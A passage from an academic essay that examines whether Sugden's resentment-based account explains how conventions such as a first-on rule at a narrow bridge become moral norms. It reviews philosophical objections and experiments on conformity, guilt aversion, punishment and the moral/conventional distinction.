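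How much the circularity matters depends on what Sugden is explaining. If the drivers already believe that it is wrong to let down someone who is reasonably relying on them, their resentment can still help to spread the more specific belief that the farther car ought to wait. But this would be Lewis's argument with a role for resentment added. Sugden wanted to do without Lewis's general presumption, so the objection threatens what is new in his account.

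### Verbeek's moral motives

In *Conventions and Cooperative Virtues*, Verbeek asks whether game theory can account for everything we ordinarily mean by a norm. He starts with a hawk–dove model of property, then considers deviance, sanctions and resentment, and concludes that sanctions and resentment presuppose moral motives.

Part of the difficulty, Verbeek explains in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, is that people who criticise a breach of a moral norm think their criticism is justified. That justification might come from a second convention, which requires people to criticise breaches of the first. Then anyone who sees a breach and says nothing has broken the second convention, so a third must require people to criticise him, and so on. Verbeek is not sure that this regress is vicious, and he thinks a conventionalist could accept it. But this account doesn't fit the bridge case very well.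 If the fisherman watches a driver push in and goes on fishing, nobody will reproach him, yet the driver who had to brake is sure that his own anger is justified.

(Resentment stopped Anderson's similar regress about punishment because people can't help feeling it. It does not stop Verbeek's, because people can think a feeling unjustified even when they can't help having it.)

Verbeek prefers to explain the justification by the virtues of trustworthiness and fairness. A trustworthy person does what those who trust her expect, and a fair person does not let down people who rely on her. Verbeek does not consider these virtues an arbitrary addition to a theory of conventions, because both are responses to what other people expect.

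In *Conventions, Norms and Law*, Verbeek (2009) claims that resentment is directed at agents, not at things such as volcanoes, and that it arises when somebody knowingly harms one's interests. If you park in my space and then explain that you didn't know it was mine, I will stop resenting the parking, though I may still resent your ignorance. Verbeek also claims that resentment depends on a pattern of expectations that support one another, and that it presupposes trustworthiness and fairness.

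Verbeek defends the last claim by comparing kinds of reliance. You rely on a cash machine to work, and you may rely on a used-car dealer to sell you a decent car because he cares about his reputation. When you expect somebody to follow a norm against his own interest, you must be relying on something else, his unwillingness to let you down. Verbeek thinks that if people had no such motives, it would be unreasonable to expect them to conform when it didn't suit them, and so unreasonable to resent them for not conforming.

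This argument applies less widely than his conclusion suggests. The driver farther from the bridge slows down because he would otherwise meet another car in the middle, so the nearer driver can rely on him without thinking him virtuous. Even where following the convention costs money, as with tipping, a waiter can expect a tip because he has been tipped before. And a man who is sold a wreck by a car dealer will surely resent it, even if he trusted the dealer only because the dealer had a reputation to protect.

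Verbeek's claim is more plausible if he means that the waiter will not think his anger *justified* unless he believes that diners owe him something. But then the virtues alone don't fully explain that belief, because we still need to know why people regard letting down a waiter as a fault. Hume would have asked the same about trustworthiness, at least when it involves promises, since he thought that keeping them was an artificial virtue.

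In a footnote, Verbeek gives a counterexample to Lewis's claim that all established conventions become norms. By convention, people mark a bottle of poisonous chemicals with a skull and bones on a yellow background. If you instead write POISON on it in clear, luminous letters, probably nobody will criticise you. This doesn't refute Sugden, because your label harms nobody. If a visitor who couldn't read English drank from the bottle, people would be angry with you for failing to warn him. The duty to warn people existed before the sticker, which is only the usual way to fulfil it. At the bridge, no earlier duty favours the nearer car, so Sugden still has something to explain there.

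### Anger before judgement

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, distinguished two kinds of resentment in a sermon of 1726. The first is sudden anger, which infants and animals can also feel, and which he compared to blinking when something gets in one's eye. The second is settled resentment, a response to injury "as distinct from pain or loss", in words quoted by Walker (2004) in *Resentment and Assurance*. Settled resentment already contains the idea of injustice, so it can't explain where that idea came from. Butler never explains how it could grow out of sudden anger, which doesn't contain the idea. He thought God had given us resentment for a purpose.

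Adam Smith comes closer to explaining it. Early in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he uses "resentment" as little more than another word for anger or fury, which people share with animals and which onlookers find disagreeable. Later in the book, resentment is the feeling that makes us want to punish somebody and want him to be sorry for the particular thing he did. Smith also describes how the simple feeling might develop into the complex one, so these need not be two emotions with the same name. We are briefly angry even with a stone that hurts us, and a child hits it and a dog barks at it. On reflection we find this unsatisfying, because the stone feels nothing. An animal can at least feel pain, but it can't understand what the pain is for. We can fully satisfy our anger only against a person who hurt us on purpose and who can come to regret it.

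Up to this point, Smith has asked only what would satisfy an angry person, without relying on any moral standard. But he then says that resentment aims to give the offender a more just sense of what he owes other people, which assumes that he owes them something. Sugden could describe this aim more modestly. The driver who had to brake wants the other driver to see the lost half-minute as he does, and to wish he had waited. He can want this without any view about who was entitled to cross. This is less than full resentment, but it is different from his annoyance at a flock of sheep.

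P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) explains resentment as a response to ill will or indifference, which we feel because we care about other people's attitudes towards us. If somebody treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt.

Whether a driver cared about holding somebody up is a plain fact about him, but people are often indifferent to one another's losses without causing resentment. Verbeek remarks that if I somehow came to believe you would give me your life savings, I could hardly call you unfair for refusing. Resentment therefore needs some measure of how much consideration to expect, and a critic will say that this must be a moral measure of how much is *due*. Sugden can reply that custom supplies the measure. The driver farther from this bridge ordinarily slows down, so one who doesn't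 is showing less consideration than drivers there are used to. The angry driver only has to be used to that amount of consideration, whether or not it is fair.

Walker defines resentment more broadly, as anger at other people's intentional acts when these threaten expectations based on norms. She criticises Jean Hampton's view that resentment defends one's rank and worth against a wrongdoer's insult. Walker points out that people also resent those who laugh too loudly or sit closer on a bench than they need to, even though these acts neither harm nor insult them. Some even resent seeing a person they look down on treated with respect. She concludes that the norm behind the resentment need not be a moral one.

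This removes only part of the circularity. On Walker's account, someone can resent bad table manners without thinking them immoral, but must still believe that the other person *should not have* behaved like that. Sugden is trying to explain how people get from merely predicting behaviour to holding such a belief. *Resentment and Morality* has a similar difficulty. It proposes that resentment is a "non-cognitive" response to violations of the interpersonal norms of one's group, meaning that it does not consist in a judgement. If a norm is just what members of the group usually do and expect, Sugden can accept this proposal. But if it is a rule that they regard as binding, we still need to know how they came to regard it that way.

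But Walker also says that people often resent others merely for upsetting an established pattern. She draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's observation that we pay no attention to what is routine, and on the suggestion that this is why we come to hold people to it. If so, the sense that someone "should not have" done something could develop from familiarity alone.

Walker and Sugden may also be describing different stages of a convention. The first drivers to use the bridge could only predict what others would do, and were simply angry when their predictions turned out wrong. Someone who learned the first-on rule from his parents will resent a breach because it breaks the rule. So if adults today think "he shouldn't have done that", this is not evidence that the first drivers did. Sugden's claim is also hard to test for this reason, because any adult who takes part in a laboratory experiment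 already has opinions about letting people down.

### What sympathy adds to anger

If resentment starts as simple anger, something has to turn it into a moral attitude. Sugden relies on onlookers' sympathy to do this, but that would not work if they sympathised only with victims whose anger they already thought right.

Kauppinen (2009), in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, discusses the same circularity in expressivism, the view that thinking something wrong consists in disapproving of it. Expressivists must mean *moral* disapproval, which they can't define without circularity as disapproval of what one thinks morally wrong. The other definitions they have tried also cover non-moral attitudes. In an example from Alexander Miller, a woman dislikes Wagner's music, approves of her own dislike and resists any pressure to give it up, but her objection is still aesthetic.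 Sugden has the same problem, because he follows Hume in treating a belief in an obligation as a kind of displeasure.

Kauppinen proposes identifying moral attitudes by how they come about. An attitude is moral only if it characteristically results from imagining what any informed and unbiased person would feel in the place of those affected. The imagined feelings, such as anger or gratitude, need not be moral themselves. Like Sugden's, this is a theory of what it is to *think* something wrong, and it leaves open what really is wrong.

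In Kauppinen's example, Paul carried John's new television up the stairs when John moved house. Now Paul is moving and asks for help, but John would rather stay at home and watch the television. We disapprove of John even though we aren't involved. Sharing Paul's displeasure can't be the whole reason, because if Paul had never helped John and they weren't close friends, we might feel just as sorry for Paul without blaming John. Drawing on Smith, Kauppinen adds that we also imagine ourselves in John's place and find that we would not have wanted to stay at home.

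The fisherman under the bridge can do the same. He would have been angry if he had had to brake. He has also slowed down hundreds of times when he was the farther driver, so he doesn't share the other driver's impulse to push in. He doesn't need to believe beforehand that the farther car ought to wait. His habit of waiting is enough, and he may have started waiting only because he was afraid of a collision.

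The word "unbiased" could bring in a moral standard, but it can also mean only that the onlooker ignores his own stake in the matter, which doesn't determine which driver he will side with. Sugden's onlookers are less impartial than Kauppinen's, though, because they follow the regularity themselves. Slave-owners who condemn a neighbour for sheltering a runaway have sympathised with one another and not with the runaway. Sugden's theory can count their attitude as a moral belief. Kauppinen might not, because he denies that everyone with strong convictions is taking part in morality, though he allows that people sometimes reach moral judgements in a partial or hasty way.

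Sugden's more permissive view seems better suited to explaining what people have actually believed. Its drawback is that any group that shares its anger only among its own members would have a morality.

Walker offers a less generous explanation of why onlookers mind. An unanswered breach shows that people can break the rule with impunity, and the onlooker may be the next victim. The fisherman, for example, has to drive home across the bridge. This explanation needs no moral standard either, but on Kauppinen's view, fear for oneself would not make the fisherman's anger moral. Walker adds that a shared sense of threat can lead people to identify with a victim they previously felt no connection to, so fear might at least prompt the sympathy that Sugden needs.

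### The neighbour, the thief and the driver

Suppose your neighbour walks his dog at seven every morning, and you set your clock by him. One day he stays in bed and goes out at eight, so you set your clock an hour slow and miss a train. Or suppose a thief robs the same shopkeeper in the same alley every Friday, until one Friday the shopkeeper takes another route home and the thief gets nothing. In both cases, someone deliberately departs from a reliable pattern, and someone who had good reason to expect it to continue is worse off. But hardly anyone would say that the neighbour ought to have got up or that the shopkeeper ought to have kept to the alley.

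Sugden's conditions exclude both cases without his having to say that you had no right to your neighbour's walk and the thief had no right to the money. That is the obvious explanation, but if he needed it, he would be relying on a moral standard.

The neighbour's walk is one man's habit, but Sugden requires a regularity that almost everyone in some population follows. You care whether he walks only because you set your clock by it. Even if the whole street went for a walk at seven, none of the walkers would care whether the others walked, so the others'-conformity condition would fail.

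The thief's case fails this condition of Sugden's more plainly. If the practice is that shopkeepers carry their takings through the alley and thieves take them, every shopkeeper would be glad if the thief stayed at home. Shopkeepers would want this even if nobody had any idea of property rights.

Verbeek's requirement that expectations support one another gives the same results. At the bridge, the fact that you expect to go first gives me a reason to stop. Your expectation that your neighbour will walk past gives him no reason to do so, and the thief's expectation gives the shopkeeper a good reason to go another way.

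A penalty kick in football can resemble the thief's case without anyone doing anything wrong. A striker has always shot penalties to the goalkeeper's left, so the goalkeeper dives that way, but this time the ball goes to his right. The goalkeeper had good grounds for his expectation, and the striker deliberately took advantage of it. The goalkeeper may be furious, but he won't think that the striker ought to have shot to the left. So we don't need the thief's guilt to explain why we dismiss his complaint.

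The answer depends partly on whose conduct we count as the regularity. Suppose ten shopkeepers walk through the alley every Friday and the thief robs one of them at random. Each has a one-in-ten chance of losing his takings. If one of them changes his route, the chance for each of the others rises to one in nine. Each shopkeeper who uses the alley therefore wants the others to keep using it, and the man who leaves slightly harms nine people who expected him to be there. Sugden's conditions seem to hold among the shopkeepers. The nine might well grumble that they should all stick together, but most of them would gladly have changed their own routes, and by Smith's test they would find it hard to condemn him.

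All of Sugden's conditions hold at the bridge, but "harmful" might still mean "worse than the victim was entitled to". One can check this in the crossroads game, where going first is worth 3 and giving way 2, compared with an average of 0.4 without any rule. Suppose cars from the left have priority. A driver from the left who has to brake because somebody pushes in gets 2, and so does a driver from the right who slows down as the rule requires, but only the driver from the left has a complaint.

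| Harm measured against | Driver with priority who has to brake | Driver who gives way under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Having no rule** | Gains 1.6 | Gains 1.6 |
| **Going first** | Loses 1 | Loses 1 |
| **What he had reason to expect** | Loses 1 | Loses nothing |

Only the last comparison distinguishes the two drivers, and Sugden's others'-conformity condition relies on it. The mutual-advantage condition instead uses the absence of any rule as its baseline, and by that comparison the driver who had to brake has nothing to complain about.

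Sugden measures harm by what a person expected. For the drivers, measuring it by what each was entitled to would give the same figures, so Sugden can seem to mean entitlement. The two measures differ for the thief, who expected the money but was not entitled to it. By Sugden's measure, the shopkeeper has harmed him. Sugden can accept this, and even that the thief is furious. The thief's anger does not become a general moral belief, because shopkeepers don't share it and other thieves would also have changed their route in the shopkeeper's place.

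The neighbour is a harder case for Sugden if the whole street sets its clocks by him and he knows it. When he doesn't appear at seven as expected, everybody is late for work. Sugden's conditions still exclude the case, because only the neighbour walks and the other residents don't follow the regularity. But it is not obvious why their shared annoyance doesn't amount to a belief that he ought to have got up. Smith's account of sympathy suggests a reason. Few of them would get up at seven every day for the sake of the street, so they can easily share his wish to stay in bed. The regular drivers at the bridge have all slowed down for other people, so they are less likely to sympathise with a driver who won't.

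This reply works best when people first conformed for nonmoral reasons, as they did at the bridge. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, people who can't share a defector's motive have themselves been cooperating against their own interest. If they cooperated because they thought defecting was unfair, they had a moral standard before they resented anybody, and Verbeek is right about them. Similarly, a diner who started tipping because she thought waiters deserved more money already had a moral standard, though one who started because her friends tipped need not have had one.

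## Experiments on conformity, disappointed expectations and anger

Sugden's argument includes claims about why people conform even when they lose something by it, and about who gets angry when somebody doesn't conform. Experimenters can test most of these claims separately.

### Nine rounds of matching colours

In *How history and convention create norms*, Guala and Mittone (2010) tested Hume's idea that conventions tend to turn into norms. Guala describes the experiment in his essay on Lewis. Students at Exeter and Trento sat at separate computers in anonymous groups of three. In each round, they clicked either a red or a blue button without knowing what the others would choose. Each earned 10 tokens if all three picked the same colour, and nothing otherwise. Each group stayed together for ten rounds and saw the result after each one.

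Coordinating was easy because at least two of the three participants in a group always chose the same colour in the first round, and the third could join them in the next. Red was on the left of the screen, where people tend to look first, and 93 of the 141 participants began with it. Red was about twice as likely as blue to become a group's convention, although blue would have worked just as well.

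Before the tenth round, one member of each group learned that her payoffs had changed:

| Her choice in the tenth round | She earns | Each partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| **The group's usual colour** | 200 | 200 |
| **The other colour** | 300 | 0 |

She also learned that her partners didn't yet know about the change but would later find out about it and her choice. She could therefore be almost certain that they would choose the usual colour. A token was worth three cents, so by switching she could gain €3, but each partner would lose €6. The game then ended and the group never met again. Only 29 per cent of the people in her position switched.

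Other participants played a single round with the same payoffs and no history. The first two players chose a colour, and the third saw their choices before making her own. Here 68 per cent of the third players switched. Nine rounds of coordination more than doubled the share who conformed, from 32 to 71 per cent.

The tenth round fits Sugden's argument well. The own-conformity condition fails because the player with the new payoffs does better by switching, but her partners want her to conform and have good reason to expect it. Guala concludes that repeated play gives a convention its own normative force, beyond self-interest and general rules against harming people. He leaves open whether this force comes from Gilbert's joint commitment or from something else. In an earlier working paper, *An Experimental Study of Conventions and Norms*, he and Mittone found that fairness norms also help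 sustain conventions.

Fairness alone can't easily explain the difference between the two games. In a group that had matched colours every time, the partners would still have 90 tokens each if the third player switched in the tenth round. In the one-shot game, the same choice would leave them with only their fee for turning up. A player who cared only about equal shares would therefore have slightly more reason to conform in the one-shot game.

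She might instead have conformed to repay her partners for nine rounds of cooperation. To check this, Guala and Mittone ran a version in which a computer made the partners' final choices, so those choices couldn't express goodwill, and found that it made no difference. The partners had made their own choices in the earlier rounds, but each had been trying to earn 10 tokens and had done nobody a favour. The difference in the order of moves between the one-shot and repeated games probably doesn't matter much either, because the third player could see the others' choices in the one-shot game and in one version of the repeated game.

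Guala also rejects the suggestion that people conformed out of mere habit. In a later experiment by Hodgson, Guala and colleagues, participants faced four rounds with the tempting payoffs and conformed about as often in the fourth as in the first. A mere habit should have weakened once they noticed the extra money.

Group feeling is harder to rule out. Three people who have succeeded together nine times may simply like one another, whereas the drivers at the narrow bridge have all followed the first-on rule many times, but usually with different people. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by moving the third player, just before the tenth round, into another group that had settled on the same colour. If she conformed there too, her loyalty would be to the convention and not only to her old partners.

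Perhaps participants also kept matching colours because they had come to think of it as the rule of the game. People will often follow a rule even when doing so loses them a surprising amount of money. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran a series of experiments with 14,034 participants. In the simplest, each person moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line while their money ran down by one unit a second. The rule in the instructions was to wait at a red light until it turned green. Waiting cost about half the money, nobody enforced the rule, and jumping the light hurt no one, yet 70 per cent waited. Among people who first had to answer questions showing that they understood what waiting would cost, 58 per cent waited.

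In the colour game nobody had stated a rule, so participants would have had to infer one from what they had been doing. Inferring a rule would still take them from regularity to obligation, but it would not require resentment. Guala and Mittone didn't ask the partners whether they were angry, or the third player whether she expected them to be. Their experiment shows that a shared history makes people more willing to conform at their own expense, but several accounts besides Sugden's could explain this.

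### Aversion to disappointing people

In 2007, the economists Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg proposed a model of guilt that closely resembles Sugden's resentment hypothesis. Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016), in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, explain that the model includes two kinds of guilt. *Simple guilt* depends only on how far the other person's outcome falls short of what you think he expected, as when a diner leaves a waiter without his usual tip. *Guilt from blame* depends on whether he will think you meant to let him down.

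Suppose you have €10 and may give any part of it to a stranger, who has no say in the matter. Economists call this the dictator game. You think he expects *e* euros, and you give him *t*, which is no more than *e*. Your utility is then

(10 − *t*) − *g*(*e* − *t*),

where *g* measures how much you mind disappointing him. Each additional euro you give costs you 1 and saves you *g* in guilt. If *g* is greater than 1, you will give exactly what he expects, and if it is less than 1, you will give nothing. Across a group of people with different values of *g*, gifts should therefore tend to rise with what the recipients expect.

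Early experiments seemed to confirm this. Participants who thought their partners expected more also tended to be more generous. But Ellingsen and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that people's generosity might instead shape their beliefs about what others expect. People often assume that others think as they do, so a generous person may suppose that everyone expects generosity. Ellingsen and colleagues therefore asked the recipients what they expected and passed on the answers before the dictators chose. According to Dhami and colleagues, the correlation between expectations and gifts was then indistinguishable from zero.

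Khalmetski and colleagues looked at individual dictators and found that opposite reactions had been cancelling out. Among those whose gifts depended on the recipient's expectation, about 70 per cent gave more when the recipient expected more, and the rest gave more when he expected less, apparently because they enjoyed surprising him. The smaller group has to react more strongly for the two to cancel out. If seven people each gave 30 cents more for every extra euro the recipient expected, and three each gave 70 cents less, the total would not change.

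Dhami and colleagues then studied a game in which two players each decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits both. A selfish player contributes nothing. They again told each player what the other really expected, and this time contributions rose with expectations across the whole group. Among participants whose behaviour showed a significant effect, guilt mattered more than the wish to surprise for 95 per cent.

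This result supports guilt aversion less directly than it seems to. If you learn that your partner expects a large contribution from you, you may also infer that he plans to make one himself. You might then contribute because you don't want to exploit him, or because you are happy to cooperate with someone who does the same. The dictator game avoids this problem, since the recipient has nothing to contribute.

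An experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gives a better idea of the motive. After dictators had decided how to divide $10, the experimenters offered each of them $9 to leave the game, and the recipient would then never learn there had been anything to share. Twenty-eight per cent accepted. They could have kept all $10 if they cared only about money, or given the recipient some if they wanted to help him, so they presumably gave up a dollar to avoid his disappointment or his bad opinion of them.

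Not every expectation has this effect. You would probably feel no guilt about disappointing a recipient who expected the whole €10. It also seems to matter who raised the expectation. In 2008 Christoph Vanberg let participants promise to cooperate, then gave some of them a new partner who had received a similar promise from somebody else and didn't know about the switch. Those given a new partner believed this person's expectations were just as high, but they were much less likely to cooperate than those who kept their original partner. They evidently cared more about keeping their own promises than about saving people from disappointment.

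Vanberg's result is awkward for Sugden, because at the narrow bridge, too, other people usually raised the expectation. However, a promise is made by one person, and it is easy to think that somebody else's promise doesn't concern you. A convention is about what everybody does, so the other driver's expectation is partly about you, even if he has never seen your car before.

Andrighetto and colleagues also found that participants' beliefs about what their partner expected did not always predict cooperation. In one version of their game, participants could send messages, and those who thought their partner expected cooperation were more likely to cooperate (a correlation of about 0.49). In two other versions, participants could also leave the game and so avoid breaking the norm openly, and the correlations were close to zero (0.02 and −0.11). Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that when nobody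 can detect a breach, people comply because they think the other person is entitled to expect compliance, not merely because he expects it.

If they are right, the diner who could slip out without tipping will respond to the waiter's expectation only if he considers it legitimate. That fits Bicchieri's account of social norms better than Sugden's account of motivation. It is less of a problem for Sugden's explanation of moral belief, since someone may condemn others for not tipping even if he wouldn't feel moved to tip when he could leave unnoticed.

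### Being let down without a promise

Sugden's argument requires that people resent breaches of a convention even when nobody promised to follow it. In *Perceiving commitments*, Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz (2021) tested a closely related proposal, that people think you are committed to doing something if you have led somebody to rely on you and both of you know it, whether or not you said you would do it.

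In their first study, 364 people read about two friends, Beth and Ashley, who are driving to the seaside. Ashley wants to leave at seven and Beth at nine, and they quarrel. That evening Beth changes her mind and sends Ashley a message saying she will be ready at seven. The next morning Ashley turns off her alarm and arrives at nine. In one version, Ashley had replied and agreed. In another, she had read the message, as Beth could see on her phone, but had not replied. In a third, the message had never reached her.

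Participants rated how wrongly Ashley had behaved and how angry they would be in Beth's place. The figures below are average ranks when all the answers are put in order from mildest to most severe:

| What Ashley did with the message | Wrongness | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| **Never received it** | 110 | 119 |
| **Read it without replying** | 213 | 208 |
| **Replied and agreed** | 233 | 227 |

Reading the message made a large difference. Replying made a small further difference that was not statistically significant. In the second study, Ann and Betty are colleagues instead of friends. Ann fails to bring data that Betty has asked for by email, and they make a poor impression at a workshop. The 123 participants again judged Ann more harshly if she had read the email, even if she had not replied. The results for anger were weaker, and only an explicit reply made participants significantly angrier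 than if the email had not reached her.

A third study, with 81 participants, was inconclusive. Its story depended on a smile and a remark about a bottle of wine, and nearly a third of the readers misunderstood what each character knew. Bonalumi and colleagues then told a different story through photographs of actors. The 238 people who saw it gave the predicted answers about both wrongness and anger.

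These studies support Sugden's claim that a breach must be deliberate. Beth loses the same two hours of sleep in every version, so people are also reacting to the fact that Ashley knew Beth was relying on her. The studies are weaker evidence about conventions, because Beth and Ashley had made a single arrangement and readers already had opinions about keeping friends waiting. Scanlon could explain the results just as well, since Ashley had offered a lift at seven and then let Beth rely on it.

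### Punishing defectors and punishing oddity

Sugden says that people resent *harmful* departures from a regularity. Some theorists of punishment make the simpler claim that people punish whatever is unusual, whether it does good or harm. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) compared this claim with the view that people punish defection as such.

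In Philippsen and colleagues' first experiment, 544 participants played a prisoner's dilemma with a different partner each time. Two cooperators gained 10 points each, and two defectors gained nothing. If only one player defected, the defector gained 20 points and the cooperator lost 10. After each round, participants could spend up to 3 points to take ten times as many from their partner. For half of the participants, 60 per cent of the partners cooperated, and for the other half 60 per cent defected. The researchers told everyone in advance what most partners would do, although a computer actually controlled the partners.

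Cooperators punished defectors more when most partners cooperated, as Sugden's theory predicts. A cooperator who meets a defector loses 10 points in either condition, but she has more reason to expect a better result when most partners cooperate. When 60 per cent of partners cooperate, she can expect to gain 2 points on average, so a defector leaves her 12 points below what she could expect. When only 40 per cent cooperate, she can expect to lose 2 points on average, so a defector leaves her 8 points below that.

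People were much less likely to punish someone who cooperated when most people defected than someone who defected when most people cooperated. Both depart from the majority, so people were not punishing all such departures equally. This fits Sugden's account, in which a defector who meets a cooperator has nothing to resent, because he gains 20 points.

Neither theory fits the finding that the few participants who defected and then punished a cooperator did so more often when most partners cooperated. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that such people may dislike the pressure to cooperate, and perhaps the do-gooders who exert it. Sugden's theory doesn't explain their reaction, since a cooperator neither harms them nor departs from the pattern.

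Even the favourable results don't show that expectation is the source of the anger. People come to a prisoner's dilemma already believing that it is mean to exploit a cooperative partner. Learning that most others cooperate may strengthen that belief rather than create it. The cooperators in the two conditions may also have been different kinds of people, because someone who cooperates among defectors has probably resigned herself to losing points.

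Onlookers may respond differently from victims. Bone, Silva and Raihani (2014), in *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, asked whether onlookers punish defection less when it is common. Punishing common behaviour usually costs more because there are more people to punish, and this alone could make onlookers seem more tolerant of it. Bone and colleagues therefore charged onlookers a fixed price however many players they punished, and found that they punished unusual behaviour no more often than typical behaviour.

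This counts somewhat against Sugden. If onlookers sympathise with people whose expectations are frustrated, they should be angrier about defection when those people had good reason to expect cooperation. Perhaps the onlookers mainly noticed who had harmed the group, or didn't think about what the other players expected. They may also have disliked the defectors so much that the difference in expectations didn't noticeably affect their anger.

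*Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation* also found a difference between victims and onlookers. Victims took longer to decide whether to punish when three people had made them an offer than when one had, but onlookers didn't. The number of people making the offer had no effect on how often people punished. These results concern punishment, which is only indirect evidence of anger. Someone can be furious and still keep her money, or punish calmly because she thinks it will do some good.

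*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* argues that people also punish to enforce harmful norms, not only to defend cooperation as in the experiments with prisoner's dilemmas. It mentions punishment for breaches of sexual purity. Sugden's theory can explain such punishment only where a breach harms somebody who expected conformity.

### Common behaviour and approved behaviour

People tend to approve of what most people do. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compared ratings of 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, and found a correlation of 0.84 between how common people thought a behaviour was and how appropriate they thought it was. People may infer that common behaviour is right, which psychologists call the common-is-moral intuition. They may also avoid behaviour they think inappropriate, which would make it rare.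 A correlation cannot distinguish these explanations, and both are probably partly true.

Gächter and colleagues provide better evidence that what people do affects what others approve of. In one experiment with 490 new participants, people who had seen others jump the red light judged jumping it less inappropriate, though they thought no worse of waiting. Jumping the light harmed nobody, so neither resentment nor sympathy for a victim can explain the change. Knowing how others behave seems to have some direct effect on what people find acceptable.

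The rule itself also had a moral effect. When Gächter and colleagues asked 99 people how most others would judge a person who jumped the light, 90 per cent said that others would consider it at least somewhat inappropriate, even though nobody had relied on the person to wait. In another experiment, jumping the light also harmed a third party by cancelling a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. The share of people who waited rose only modestly, from 55 to 61 per cent (about 7 percentage points before rounding).

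Sugden doesn't claim that harm and resentment are the only source of moral belief, so these results are compatible with his argument. But they make it harder to confirm, because if people already disapprove of breaking an arbitrary and harmless rule, their disapproval at the bridge may have little to do with the driver who had to brake.

### Separating frustrated expectation from loss

Sugden's best-supported psychological claim is that people's willingness to conform depends on what they believe others do and expect. Gächter and colleagues asked people what they would do if different numbers of others followed the rule about the red light. 29 per cent said they would wait if hardly anyone else did, and 56 per cent if nearly everyone did. The experiments on guilt aversion mostly support the claim too, although people clearly don't care about every expectation.

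Sugden's claim that people resent a breach of a convention because it frustrates an expectation has much weaker support. None of these experiments tests this causal claim in a practice that was morally neutral when it began. They also don't test whether onlookers share the victim's anger only if they follow the practice themselves.

The crossroads game could provide such a test. Suppose many people play it on computers, with a new partner each time and no mention of a rule. In some sessions, a few programmed drivers start by giving way to cars from the left, and the other players gradually copy them. In other sessions, the custom comes to favour cars from the right.

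Once almost everyone follows the local custom, the experimenters add a short delay that allows a driver to brake if the other car doesn't slow down. They then look for crossings where a car from the right goes first and a car from the left brakes. The left-hand driver always gets 2 and would always have got 3 by going first, so these crossings differ only in what she expected. In some of the sessions where cars from the left have priority, she also learns beforehand that the other driver has pushed in at each of his last ten crossings.

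Afterwards, she says how angry she is and may pay to reduce the other driver's earnings. Three explanations of her anger make different predictions:

| Situation of the driver from the left | If loss alone causes anger | If a frustrated expectation is needed | If breaking an accepted rule causes anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She has priority, and the other driver is a stranger** | Angry | Angry | Angry |
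| **She has priority, but the other driver is known for pushing in** | Equally angry | Much less angry | At least as angry |
| **The other driver has priority** | Equally angry | Not angry | Not angry |

The known offender is the most informative case, though Sugden could say that people who had often been angry at breaches would come to resent him too. So the experimenters would need to find out when each reaction first appears. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* offers a useful model. It asked participants on each of 28 days what they expected others to do and what they thought others should do, and it gave them only one opportunity to punish, at the end, so that punishment could not affect earlier behaviour. In the crossroads game, it would be better to ask different people at different stages, because repeatedly asking someone what drivers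 *ought* to do might suggest to her that there is something they ought to do.

If drivers were angry about breaches before they believed that anyone ought to give way, this would support Sugden's order of explanation. If they became angry only after they believed it, Verbeek's view that resentment depends on a moral standard would look more likely.

The experimenters could then show a recording of the first situation in the table to other people. Some would come from sessions with the same custom, some from sessions with the opposite custom, and some would never have played but would have read a description of the custom in the recording. Sugden's theory predicts that people who had followed the same custom would be the angriest on the braking driver's behalf. If those who had only read about it were just as angry, that would mean onlookers need to understand a convention, but not follow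 it, to share the victim's resentment.

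## Are conventions felt as moral rules or only as social ones?

People can think that one ought to do something without thinking it morally wrong not to. For example, a dinner guest ought to put her knife and fork together after eating, but few hosts would think worse of her character if she left them apart. If drivers think the farther car ought to wait only in this sense, then people follow the first-on rule under social pressure, but the rule has no moral force. Research on children gives some reason to suspect this, because they seem to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones at a very early age.

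### Hitting and pyjamas

The psychologist Elliot Turiel began research on this question in the 1970s. He thought that even young children treat morality and convention as separate subjects. His teacher Lawrence Kohlberg, like Jean Piaget before him, had thought that young children see all rules alike, as things that adults impose. In Kohlberg's view, "wrong" means little more to a child of five than "likely to bring punishment".

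To show this, he needed a way to tell which kind of judgement a child was making. According to *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took several conditions that philosophers had proposed for moral judgements and turned them into questions. An experimenter describes a short incident, such as one child pushing another off a swing, and then asks about it. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, summarise the questions and the typical answers roughly as follows:

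| Question | Hitting another child | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| **How serious is it?** | More serious | Less serious |
| **Would it be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it?** | No | Yes |
| **Would it be all right in another place or at another time?** | No | Yes |
| **Why is it wrong?** | It hurts somebody, is unfair or violates a right | It breaks the local rule or disrupts school life |

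Children gave the moral pattern of answers about stealing and destroying other people's things, and the conventional pattern about chewing gum in class and calling the teacher by her first name. Most could tell the two kinds of rule apart by their fourth birthday. Morton (1998), in *Default assumptions of good behavior*, reports that children as young as two and three-quarters noticed when either kind of rule was being broken. Researchers have since found the same distinction in adults and in several countries and religions. These findings are strong evidence against Kohlberg's and Piaget's theories.

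Some of the contrast may come from the choice of examples, since hitting someone is much more serious than wearing pyjamas. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral and conventional breaches that children considered equally serious. The children did not distinguish the two kinds of breach by whether they depended on a rule, or give different reasons for them, and they tended to think the conventional behaviour more obligatory than the moral behaviour.

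Suppose we put Turiel's questions to a driver who regularly uses the narrow bridge. He will agree that the farther car could go first if the highway authority put up a sign saying so, and that drivers at another bridge may follow a different rule. Both answers treat the rule as a convention. But if asked why pushing in is wrong, he will probably mention the driver who had to brake, which is a moral reason. The rule therefore fits neither column of the table, though his first two answers still count against Sugden.

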